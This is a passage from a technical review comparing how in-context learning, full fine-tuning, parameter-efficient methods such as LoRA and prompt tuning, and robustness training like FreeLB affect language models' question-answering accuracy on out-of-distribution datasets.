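Models may also have seen public test sets in pretraining. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided this by inventing formal languages, sets of symbol strings that a grammar generates. For example, one rule expands a symbol into "9 8 7" or "8 7" with equal probability.

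A model received valid strings without instructions, either in its prompt or as training data. The score is the chance that it then gave a new valid string a higher probability than a string with a single mistake, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Across 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning scored above 0.99 when given enough strings, such as 512. In-context learning, with up to 32 strings in the prompt, had average scores ranging from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen models. Fine-tuning also did better in most models when both methods used the same number of strings.

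For the OOD test, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar. In-context learning and fine-tuning did about equally well, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule. This resembles the testbed, where the best in-context model trailed the best fine-tuned one only on SQuAD. Measured against a trend through the fine-tuned models, in-context learning would probably have positive effective robustness here too. The evidence comes mainly from the language with one changed rule, because a tie is not informative when both methods fail.

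Ghosh and colleagues also repeated the comparison on MNLI and, like Mosbach and colleagues, found that fine-tuning did better on out-of-distribution data. They suspect that the models were pretrained on some of this data. That is possible, but such exposure could help a prompted model as much as a fine-tuned one, so it does not obviously explain fine-tuning's advantage.

They criticise Awadalla and colleagues for fine-tuning for only two to five passes over the training data. I don't think this matters much. SQuAD has tens of thousands of training examples, so two passes are a normal amount of training, and most of the testbed's few-shot models were trained for ten or more.

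### Facts in the prompt and facts in training

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model can use new facts. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then tested it on conclusions that follow from the documents.

One dataset describes fictional celebrities. For some of them, the documents always give the name, such as "Daphne Barrington", before the description, such as the director of a certain film. The test gives the description and four names to choose from. With all the documents in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, scoring below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because it tended to choose names that had followed a description in training.

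The difference was smaller on a richer set of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, in which nonsense words replaced all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. In-context learning was still better at reversing and combining facts, but it brought little improvement for categories about which the articles gave only one fact.

Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from the documents in its prompt and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then improved a great deal, doing about as well as in-context learning and often better. Its original failure therefore seems to come largely from what the training text left unstated.

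These experiments have limited bearing on extractive question answering, where the input includes the passage under either method. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD does not need to remember facts from its training passages to answer a question about an Amazon review. The results matter more for systems that must answer from memory. The experiments used only one model, and Lampinen and colleagues note that the nonsense words may have interfered with its reasoning.

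### Solved examples from another dataset

In-context learning can also lose accuracy when the solved examples differ from the test questions. The testbed's solved examples all came from SQuAD, so every OOD result for in-context learning includes the effect of this mismatch.

Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar (2025), in *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification*, measured how a mismatch between prompt examples and test inputs affects classification accuracy in six families of open models. The examples differed from the test inputs in subject area or dialect, or the test inputs were adversarial. Accuracy was well below its level with matching examples, and it fell further as the number of examples rose. Zero-shot prompts, which contained no examples but described the target data in words, closed the gap.

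In question answering, a mismatch between the prompt examples and the test dataset does not always lower a model's score. Si and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with eight examples from the source datasets and then with eight from each target dataset, and its average score was 77.2 F1 with both sets of prompts. They suggest that the examples mainly tell the model what the task is. But their source examples came from six datasets, which probably made the prompt more varied than SQuAD alone would have, and equal averages over six targets don't rule out a gain on one of them.

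Fine-tuning can affect how well a model uses examples in its prompt. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) examined this in translation, semantic parsing and database query writing. In translation, ordinary fine-tuning made models less accurate than the original model when the prompt contained an example very similar to the test input. Fine-tuning a model on SQuAD might therefore make it harder to adapt later by putting a few examples from the new text in the prompt.

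Malu and colleagues also trained models with solved examples in the prompt. Models trained with random examples learned to ignore even closely related ones. Models trained only with examples similar to the input did worse on inputs with no close match and were more prone to copying answers. A mixture of random and similar examples worked best overall.

### Effective robustness with two in-distribution test sets

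The measure may exaggerate the advantage of prompting, because SQuAD is not really in-distribution for zero-shot models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) investigates the same problem in image classification.

CLIP is a type of model that learns from images and their captions. It can sort images into classes without training on labelled examples, so it is roughly the counterpart of a zero-shot language model. Earlier studies found that its effective robustness was remarkably high, using ImageNet as their only in-distribution test set.

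Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models on a plot with ImageNet accuracy along the horizontal axis, but mostly below them when that axis showed accuracy on a YFCC test set. Each group looked more robust when the horizontal axis showed accuracy on a test set from the same source as the other group's training data, because it scored lower there.

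Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once, which replaces the baseline line with a plane:

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x \, \text{logit}(x) + w_y \, \text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, expit is the inverse of the logit, and the weights and b come from a regression over many models. Effective robustness is still observed OOD accuracy minus predicted accuracy. To cover many combinations of x and y, Shi and colleagues trained models on subsets of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. The captioned images had no class labels, so the researchers created labels by matching captions to class names.

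The table gives average effective robustness over four OOD test sets, in percentage points. LAION is another collection of captioned images.

| Models | With one ID test set | With two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| Trained on LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| Trained on ImageNet, in the LAION comparison | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| CLIP models trained on LAION by others | +22.59 | +1.30 |

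Part of this change comes from the method. Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to the models in the first three rows, and the second accuracy strongly indicates which dataset a model learned from, so the fit can account for much of the difference between the groups. The last row is better evidence because those models were not used in the fit. Even there, an advantage of 7.5 points remained on one of the four test sets.

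The invented models from earlier illustrate what this could mean for question answering. The fully fine-tuned model scored 90 on SQuAD and 70 on new data, while the in-context model scored 78 and 70, giving the in-context model an effective robustness of +17. Suppose a second ID test set has questions about web text like that used in pretraining, and the fine-tuned model scores 72 on it and the in-context model 82. With weights of 0.4 for SQuAD and 0.6 for the web test, and b = −0.6, the plane predicts a new-data score of 70 for the fine-tuned model and 69 for the in-context one, so the in-context model's effective robustness falls from +17 to +1.

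The in-context model still scores 70 on the new data, but now because that data resembles text it already handles well, not because it is better at handling unfamiliar text.

Shi and colleagues leave language models to future work. Applying their method to language models would require knowing what each model was trained on, which rules out most commercial models. The method also assumes that the two in-distribution test sets are closer to each other than to the out-of-distribution data, but SQuAD may not be closer to general web text than Reddit posts are. A test with OLMo, whose pretraining data is public, looks feasible, but someone would have to write questions about passages from that data.

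### Exposure to the test data in pretraining

Pretraining can raise accuracy on a supposedly new dataset in two ways. The pretraining data may include similar text, such as other product reviews, which should also help the model with reviews outside the dataset. The model may also have learned the answers to the test questions, which raises its score without making it better at answering questions about new passages.

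To test whether models already knew the answers, Wu and colleagues left out the passage. Four OLMo models of up to 13 billion parameters correctly answered only 2 to 6 per cent of SQuAD's questions and 3 to 9 per cent of HotpotQA's. They answered over 50 per cent correctly on SQuAD 2.0, but probably not because they remembered the answers, since the prompt allowed "unanswerable", which is the correct answer to many of that dataset's questions.

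Si and colleagues found that GPT-3, without any passages, answered 73.8 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA and about 40 per cent of those in Natural Questions with an exact match. Trivia questions make sense on their own and often concern well-known facts, whereas many SQuAD questions are hard to answer without the paragraph they came from.

This difference could bias effective robustness in favour of large prompted models. If a model can answer many TriviaQA questions from memory but few SQuAD questions, memory raises its OOD score but not its ID score. The model then lies above the baseline trend even if it reads unfamiliar passages no better than other models. Smaller fine-tuned models have stored fewer facts and would benefit less.

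Exposure to text during pretraining is unlikely to explain all of the advantage in the testbed. Prompted models were above the trend on most of the OOD datasets, including several whose questions depend on the passage. Exposure also cannot easily explain why GPT models lost effective robustness with more SQuAD training, because the text they had seen in pretraining stayed the same. It could still explain why they had an advantage at first, since fine-tuning may have moved them away from text they had handled well before.

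### Where the results conflict

Researchers disagree about fine-tuning partly because they use the word for different procedures. Mosbach and colleagues trained models on 16 examples and kept the original output layer. In the testbed, few-shot prompt fine-tuning was also more robust than the baseline, which was full fine-tuning on all of SQuAD. The finding that light fine-tuning can match in-context learning therefore doesn't contradict the finding that full fine-tuning has lower effective robustness than either.

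Liu and colleagues compared zero-shot models with prompt fine-tuning, and Awadalla and colleagues compared them with full fine-tuning in the testbed. These different baselines may explain part of the apparent conflict between their zero-shot results. If light prompt fine-tuning is above the full fine-tuning trend, a zero-shot model can match the prompt fine-tuning trend and still be above the full fine-tuning one. The studies still disagree about the effect of the first few examples. In the testbed, zero-shot GPT models had more effective robustness than the same models after fine-tuning, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments, using no examples brought no extra benefit. The tasks were different, so both results may be right.

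Ghosh and colleagues got conflicting results when they compared prompting and fine-tuning on MNLI and formal languages. They found fine-tuning better on out-of-distribution data in one case and no difference in the other, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the data even within a single study.

For question answering, the best controlled evidence still comes from the testbed's series of GPT models with increasing amounts of SQuAD training. It suggests that this training reduces effective robustness, possibly by distorting features from pretraining. But those models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and Mosbach and colleagues found that the comparison between methods changed considerably above that size. Testing models of 7 billion parameters or more on the same 15 datasets, with the same examples used either in the prompt or for training, would show whether the effect holds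 for the models people now use.

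## Parameter-efficient fine-tuning: conflicting results

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) argue in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* that if fine-tuning on SQuAD distorts what a model learned in pretraining, freezing most of the weights should limit the damage. They reason that a frozen model cannot change its general understanding of language. With few weights to train, it also has less capacity to memorise cues that predict answers only in the training data.

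This is plausible, but freezing the weights does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. A pretrained model can detect which words a question and a passage share, and training a few weights may be enough to make it rely on that overlap. Freezing may also limit how much the model learns from SQuAD that would help on other datasets. Lester and colleagues found that training very few weights improved scores on new datasets, but Awadalla and colleagues found no noticeable effect on robustness.

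### How the methods work

Adapters are small layers inserted between a model's frozen layers. Each adapter shrinks a word's vector h to a few numbers, applies a simple non-linear function f, expands the result to full size and adds it to the original vector:

$$h \leftarrow h + W_{\text{up}} \, f(W_{\text{down}} \, h)$$

Training changes only the two small matrices in each adapter. The testbed included two adapter designs, named after the researchers who proposed them. The Houlsby design puts two adapters in each block of the model, and the Pfeiffer design puts one. In BERT-Large, Houlsby adapters increase the number of weights by 2 to 4 per cent.

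Prompt tuning, which is different from prompt fine-tuning, puts trained vectors before the vectors that represent the input text, without adding layers to the model. The trained vectors work like an instruction but need not correspond to real words. In the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion weights, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 vectors has 409,600 numbers, or about 0.004 per cent of the model's size. Prefix tuning also adds trained vectors, but at every layer, and they typically amount to 0.1 to 1 per cent of the model's size.

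LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds a trained correction to some of the model's existing weight matrices. For a pretrained matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the new matrix as

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that scales the correction. The number r, called the rank, is usually between 8 and 64. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model.

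The product BA is as large as W₀ but much less free to vary. With r = 1, for example, if B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 4), then

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the second row has to be a multiple of the first. With r = 16, every row of the correction is a mixture of the same 16 rows.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is a typical size for a layer in a model with 7 billion weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 16,777,216 weights in the matrix. LoRA with rank 16 trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, 0.8 per cent as many.

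After training, a developer can add BA to W₀ and store the sum as a single matrix, so the model runs as fast as before. Adapters remain separate layers. Hu and colleagues found that adapters made GPT-2 Medium 20 to 30 per cent slower when it processed one short input at a time.

### Prompt tuning on SQuAD

Lester and colleagues trained T5 on SQuAD three times with prompt tuning and three times with full fine-tuning, choosing checkpoints by their SQuAD scores. They tested the models on six of the datasets that Awadalla and colleagues later used. The table gives mean F1 and the standard deviation across runs.

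| Dataset | Text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (ID) | Wikipedia | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | Science textbooks | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Medical abstracts | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +1.2 |
| RACE | English exams | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 | +0.9 |
| RelationExtraction | Wikipedia | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 | +0.4 |
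| DuoRC | Film plots | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | −1.8 |

Prompt tuning scored 2.0 points higher on average over the six OOD datasets, but TextbookQA accounts for the whole gain. On the other five, it averaged 0.1 points lower.

The two methods have almost the same SQuAD score, so their OOD scores should also be almost the same. On the invented baseline trend used earlier (a = 0.8, b = −0.9), a drop from 94.9 to 94.8 on SQuAD predicts a drop of 0.3 points on the new data. Prompt tuning therefore did about 2.3 points better than its SQuAD score predicts, or 0.2 points better without TextbookQA.

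The gain on TextbookQA is much larger than the variation between runs, but the losses on DuoRC and DROP are not, so they may be due to chance. The 0.9-point gain on RACE is also uncertain, since it amounts to about six of the 674 questions.

Lester and colleagues suggest that prompt tuning helps more when the new text differs more from SQuAD's, and note that DROP, like SQuAD, comes from Wikipedia. TextbookQA and BioASQ fit that pattern, but DuoRC does not, since its film plots, retold by different writers, are hardly closer to SQuAD's text than BioASQ's medical abstracts are. Passage length doesn't explain the TextbookQA result either, because DuoRC's passages are slightly longer than TextbookQA's.

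Some of the gain may come from extra pretraining. T5 was first trained to fill gaps marked with special symbols, and a prompt alone has trouble overriding this behavior. Lester and colleagues therefore trained it for another 100,000 steps on continuing ordinary text before applying prompt tuning. In their main experiments, on the SuperGLUE language-understanding tasks, the fully fine-tuned models started from the original T5, without this extra training. If the SQuAD experiment followed the same procedure, the two methods differed in their starting models as well as in the number of weights trained.

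A smaller experiment on recognising paraphrases also gave mixed results. Prompt tuning was 3.2 percentage points more accurate when the model was trained on pairs of Quora questions and tested on sentences from news articles. When the datasets were swapped, its accuracy was 0.5 points higher but its F1 was 1.2 points lower. Lester and colleagues do not report scores on the training tasks, so readers cannot tell how much of these differences could be predicted from in-distribution accuracy.

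### The null result in the testbed

Awadalla and colleagues tested Houlsby and Pfeiffer adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA on models of several sizes and architectures. Some models marked the answer in the passage, and others wrote it out as text. In both groups, the parameter-efficient models were not noticeably more or less robust than those with all their weights fine-tuned.

The parameter-efficient models trained for 10 or 15 passes through SQuAD, compared with two to five for full fine-tuning. The extra training might have cancelled some of the benefit of freezing, although in image classification longer training mostly moved models along the trend.

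The evidence for this null result is a plot of average scores, mostly with one run per model. An advantage as large as in-context learning's would have been visible, but one of about a point could easily have been missed.

### Do the two results really conflict?

Averaging may explain most of the disagreement. The six differences that Lester and colleagues found add up to 12.0 points. If prompt tuning had made no difference on the testbed's other nine datasets, the average over all 15 would have risen by only 0.8 points. A gain as large as the one on TextbookQA could therefore occur without visibly changing the average.

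Prompt tuning's advantage is about the same in raw OOD score and effective robustness because the SQuAD scores are nearly equal. The choice of measure therefore doesn't resolve this disagreement, though it resolves some others.

The studies also tested different methods, and the testbed did not include prompt tuning. Lester and colleagues argue that adapters change the function a model applies to its input, while prompt tuning changes only the input. This difference could affect robustness, but prefix tuning works in a similar way and showed no benefit in the testbed. The design of the prompt may also affect robustness. *Vector-Quantized Input-Contextualized Soft Prompts for Natural Language Understanding* (2022) compared ordinary prompt tuning with a version whose prompt depends on the input. The input-dependent version had a higher average OOD score with five of the six training datasets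 and about the same score with the sixth.

Model size is another possible explanation. On SuperGLUE, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning only in the largest T5, with 11 billion weights. *MPrompt* (2023) also reports lower scores for prompt tuning than for full fine-tuning in most of its reading-comprehension comparisons. Lester and colleagues don't state which T5 they used for the SQuAD experiment, but its score of 94.9 suggests one of the larger ones, since the fully fine-tuned T5-3B scored about the same in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Freezing might help large models more because they have more general ability to preserve. Neither study tests this, and Lester and colleagues report dataset-shift results for only one model size.

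### LoRA against full fine-tuning on SQuAD

LoRA can match full fine-tuning on SQuAD itself. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Deconvolution in Subspace* (2025), a DeBERTa model scored 92.9 F1 with LoRA and 92.7 with full fine-tuning. It scored 91.5 with Houlsby adapters and 91.7 with Pfeiffer adapters.

Few recent studies compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on out-of-distribution question answering. In the closest one, *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on SQuAD and tested it on five adversarially edited versions of the dataset. This measures robustness to adversarial edits rather than to dataset shift, but it illustrates how these two meanings of "robust" can lead to opposite conclusions.

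The predicted scores below are a rough illustration. They are based on an assumed trend that has a slope of 0.8 on the logit scale and passes through the fully fine-tuned model's scores.

| Method | SQuAD F1 | Average F1 on edited passages | Drop | Predicted F1 on edited passages | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.2 | 10.7 | 79.2 | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 87.0 | 77.3 | 9.7 | 75.2 | +2.1 |
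| LoRA, rank 16 | 87.6 | 77.9 | 9.7 | 76.0 | +1.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 87.4 | 77.0 | 10.4 | 75.7 | +1.3 |

Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning is more robust, and it has the highest score on the edited passages. But LoRA's scores there are higher than this trend predicts from its SQuAD scores. The fully fine-tuned model is still the better choice for a developer because it scores higher on both kinds of passage. The positive numbers in the last column are weak evidence for LoRA because they depend on an assumed slope and a single baseline model, and earlier SQuAD models were widely scattered around the trend on edited passages.

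On adversarial classification tests, LoRA looked worse than full fine-tuning. With LoRA, RoBERTa-base scored lower on the edited examples and dropped further from its score on the original ones. It averaged 90.0 on the original examples and 30.9 on the edited ones with LoRA, compared with 88.7 and 36.6 with full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-large, the gap on edited examples was smaller, with averages of 54.0 for LoRA and 55.4 for full fine-tuning.

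Liu, Xu and colleagues also prove that full fine-tuning can produce every model that a parameter-efficient method can, but not the other way round. This doesn't settle which method is more robust, because the models that only full fine-tuning can produce include ones that fit SQuAD's peculiarities more closely, and training may well produce one of those.

LoRA's lower SQuAD score in this experiment may partly reflect its training settings. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying prompts by safety. Choosing a learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each method raised LoRA's score by 1.9 percentage points and lowered full fine-tuning's by 0.6. The two then performed equally well, at 84.5 and 84.1 per cent. A poor learning rate can therefore make LoRA look less accurate than it is.

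### Forgetting

Most recent research on LoRA is about whether a model keeps its old abilities when it learns a new task. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on programming or mathematics and measured forgetting with three benchmarks of common sense and school science.

After four passes through a set of coding questions and answers, a model trained using LoRA with rank 16 solved 36 per cent of the programming test problems. The figure was 42 per cent with rank 64 and 50 per cent with rank 256, which equalled the best result from full fine-tuning. On the old benchmarks, the model averaged 41 per cent after full fine-tuning and 51 per cent after LoRA with rank 64. LoRA with rank 256 also caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

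The difference was much smaller in mathematics. With similar question-and-answer training, LoRA with rank 256 scored 63.4 per cent on the maths test and full fine-tuning scored 64.2. After 16 passes, LoRA averaged 56.7 on the old benchmarks and full fine-tuning averaged 55.9. Full fine-tuning balanced learning and forgetting slightly better.

Biderman and colleagues suggest that low ranks did better in mathematics because maths problems in English are closer than code to the pretraining text. SQuAD's Wikipedia passages are presumably closer still. If models also forget less when the new data is closer to the pretraining text, there may be little forgetting for LoRA to prevent when a model learns from SQuAD, which would fit the null result in the testbed.

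In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) checked whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning only because it learns less. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks until both methods were equally accurate, and LoRA still forgot less.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then compared each weight matrix's singular vectors, the main directions in which it transforms its input, before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to existing directions, whereas LoRA added strong new directions unlike any in the pretrained matrix. Weakening these "intruder dimensions", as they call them, reduced forgetting with little effect on the new task. In one Llama 2 model, forgetting fell by a third and accuracy on the new task fell by 0.1 per cent.

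Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning depends on how developers use it. It forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates, and also when RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row. In *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA's forgetting score was higher than full fine-tuning's in one setting (6.6 against 5.3) and lower in another (0.4 against 2.7). In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA lost a substantial amount of its old performance, and penalizing certain weight changes recovered about 4 percentage points.

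Full fine-tuning can also make a model unusable for its original task. *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) trained a model to decide which searches to run before answering a question about an image. The model could still answer ordinary questions about images after training with LoRA, but not after full fine-tuning.

### Old abilities and new datasets

Shuttleworth and colleagues describe forgetting as a change in out-of-distribution performance, but it is not the same as a loss of accuracy under dataset shift. A test of forgetting measures whether a model can still do what it did before fine-tuning. Testing a SQuAD-trained model on NewsQA, by contrast, measures an ability that the model may have largely learned from SQuAD. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on SQuAD more than tripled T5-3B's F1 on NewsQA. If the model had forgotten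 nothing but also learned nothing during fine-tuning, that score would not have changed.

Forgetting matters more when the pretrained model can already answer the new questions. A large model that does well on NewsQA zero-shot could lose some of that ability when fine-tuned on SQuAD, and LoRA might then help. Whether LoRA helps depends on how much the model also learns from SQuAD, which a common-sense test cannot measure.

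Forgetting and out-of-distribution accuracy are easy to confuse because researchers use some of the same benchmarks for both. Biderman and colleagues use ARC, a set of school science questions, as one of their three tests of forgetting. In *BaRA*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it as an out-of-distribution test. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, and tested it on ARC and on the chemistry and physics questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

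BaRA is a modified form of LoRA. Ordinary LoRA with rank 8 uses all eight components of its correction for every input. BaRA scales each component by two numbers, one learned for the layer (Φ) and one calculated from the input (θ), and encourages many of them to be close to zero:

$$y = W_0 x + B\,(\Phi \odot \theta(x))$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying corresponding entries. BaRA also represents Φ and θ as probability distributions, which should make the model less overconfident. BLoB, one of the methods Duan and colleagues compared with BaRA, does something similar for one of LoRA's two matrices. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

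| Method | OpenBookQA (ID) | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Chemistry | Physics | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 92.3 | 90.9 | 95.6 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 73.1 |
| Ensemble of LoRA models | 92.7 | 90.8 | 95.7 | 53.3 | 53.9 | 73.4 |
| BLoB | 91.7 | 92.5 | 96.1 | 54.7 | 53.7 | 74.2 |
| BaRA | 91.3 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 55.7 | 54.2 | 74.5 |

BaRA averaged 1.3 points more than ordinary LoRA on the new datasets despite scoring 1.0 point less on OpenBookQA, so it did better than its in-distribution score would predict. But the chemistry and physics tests have only about 100 questions each, so BaRA's 2.7-point lead in chemistry is about three questions. BaRA beat BLoB by only 0.2 points on average. Duan and colleagues describe gains of 3 to 7 per cent over other Bayesian methods in chemistry and physics, which is true for the weakest of those methods but not for BLoB.

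The improvement in calibration, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is more convincing. The average calibration error on the new datasets fell from 14.4 per cent with ordinary LoRA to 8.1 per cent with BaRA.

All nine methods that Duan and colleagues compared with BaRA are versions of LoRA or ways of training it. The comparison omits full fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether freezing most of the weights improves robustness. It also omits the original Qwen model, which had probably learned much of this science in pretraining. BaRA's higher scores could therefore mean that the model learned more from OpenBookQA that was useful on the other tests, or that it lost less of what it had learned before.

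## Methods meant to improve robustness

Robustness interventions are changes to training meant to make a model more robust, whereas adapters and LoRA are mainly meant to save computing resources. In image classification, Taori and colleagues found no intervention that consistently helped on naturally collected test sets.

Methods for making question-answering models more robust change either the training objective, how far the weights move from their pretrained values, or the training data. Some of the data methods use text or examples from the new dataset, so their results need to be considered separately. Training on Amazon reviews should improve a model's accuracy on Amazon reviews, but that improvement is little evidence of how the model would perform on a dataset it has never seen.

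### Training on slightly altered inputs

Before a language model processes a word, it turns the word into a vector called an embedding. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, add a small vector δ to the embeddings X of each training example. They choose δ to make the loss L as large as possible, then train the weights θ to keep even that loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X + \delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

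Here y is the correct answer and ε limits the size of δ. Finding the worst δ exactly is impractical, so FreeLB approximates it in K steps. It starts from a random δ, calculates the direction g in which the loss rises fastest, and moves δ a distance α that way:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta_t + \alpha \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

The symbol Π means that δ is shrunk back to size ε if it has grown larger than that. For example, if the embedding had only two numbers, g = (3, 4) and α = 0.1 would give a step of (0.06, 0.08). The calculation that gives g also gives the gradient for the model's weights, with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these weight gradients over all K steps and then updates the weights once, so the model learns from K altered versions of each example.

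On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. Zhu and colleagues point out that this kind of training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, sometimes by 10 per cent or more. But GLUE mostly tests models on examples from the datasets they trained on, so the gains reflect in-distribution (ID) accuracy.

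R3F is a cheaper method with a similar aim. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, replace the search for the worst δ with random noise z, and penalise the model if the noise changes its output:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \, KL_S\big(p(x) \,\Vert\, p(x+z)\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here p(x) is the model's probability distribution over possible outputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL_S measures how far apart two distributions are:

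$$KL_S(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i) \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose a model gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being the first word of the answer. If noise changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.08. If noise changes them to 0.5 each, the penalty is about 0.88. The penalty doesn't depend on the correct answer, so being wrong both with and without noise doesn't increase it.

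Counted in forward passes, an ordinary training step costs 3, an R3F step 4, and a FreeLB step at least 6.

Aghajanyan and colleagues wanted to prevent what they call representational collapse, in which fine-tuning on one task destroys features useful for others. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on film-review sentiment, froze it, and trained a new output layer for each of six other tasks. Their methods gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning on all six.

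The test of R3F across languages is closer to dataset shift. A multilingual model was fine-tuned on natural language inference in English and tested in 15 languages. R3F raised its average accuracy from 80.9 to 81.2 per cent and its English accuracy from 89.1 to 89.4 per cent, so the other languages gained no more on average than English did.

#### Results on question answering

Awadalla and colleagues applied FreeLB and R3F to encoder-only models, which they fine-tuned on SQuAD and tested on their 15 out-of-distribution datasets. Neither method moved the models noticeably off the baseline trend. As with the parameter-efficient methods, the evidence is a plot of averages, which could hide a small effect. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found more positive results because they did not test dataset shift in question answering.

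The settings may also have made R3F too weak to have much effect. The noise added to each number in the embeddings had a standard deviation of 0.00001. For a 300-token input to a model with 1,024 numbers per token, the whole noise vector would have a length of about 0.006, roughly a hundredth of the largest change that the FreeLB setting allowed (0.6).

Even with stronger noise, there is good reason to doubt that this kind of training helps under dataset shift. Reddit posts differ from Wikipedia paragraphs in their words, their structure and the questions that can be asked about them, and these differences are larger than a slight change to the embeddings. A model can therefore be stable in a small region around every SQuAD example and still do badly on Reddit posts.

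Stability also doesn't prevent shortcuts. In the Super Bowl example, the same team name stays nearest to "AFC" after a tiny change to the embeddings, so the shortcut still gives the right answer and neither method discourages it. In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) mention a similar shortcut, in which a model picks its answer from a sentence in a particular position because the answer was usually there in training. Noise in the embeddings doesn't discourage this shortcut either, because it doesn't change the order of the sentences.

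Yuan and colleagues tested FreeLB on BOSS, the benchmark they built to compare fine-tuned and prompted models. BOSS covers five language tasks, and its question-answering part has three OOD datasets, NewsQA, SearchQA and AdversarialQA. AdversarialQA uses SQuAD's passages, but people wrote its questions while testing them on a model they were trying to make fail.

Besides FreeLB, Yuan and colleagues tried focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly, and label smoothing, which trains the model not to put all its probability on one answer. The last column below is a rough prediction from each model's SQuAD score, based on an assumed trend with a slope of 0.8 on the logit scale that passes through the plain fine-tuned model.

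| Training of T5 | SQuAD F1 | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | SearchQA | OOD average | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 93.1 | 51.2 | 63.8 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| FreeLB | 93.5 | 51.1 | 65.0 | 39.6 | 51.9 | 52.0 |
| Focal loss | 93.0 | 50.6 | 64.0 | 36.0 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| Label smoothing | 93.3 | 50.9 | 64.0 | 34.5 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

FreeLB raised scores on the new datasets by about a point, almost exactly the gain expected from its slightly higher SQuAD score. It made the model a little better overall but not more robust for its level of accuracy, which fits Awadalla and colleagues' result. Differences this small could also come from chance variation between training runs.

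FreeLB was the most effective method across BOSS, improving scores on over half of the datasets. No method helped on every dataset within a task. The worst, an ensemble designed to counter known biases, lowered scores on almost every dataset it was tested on, though Yuan and colleagues could not apply it to question answering.

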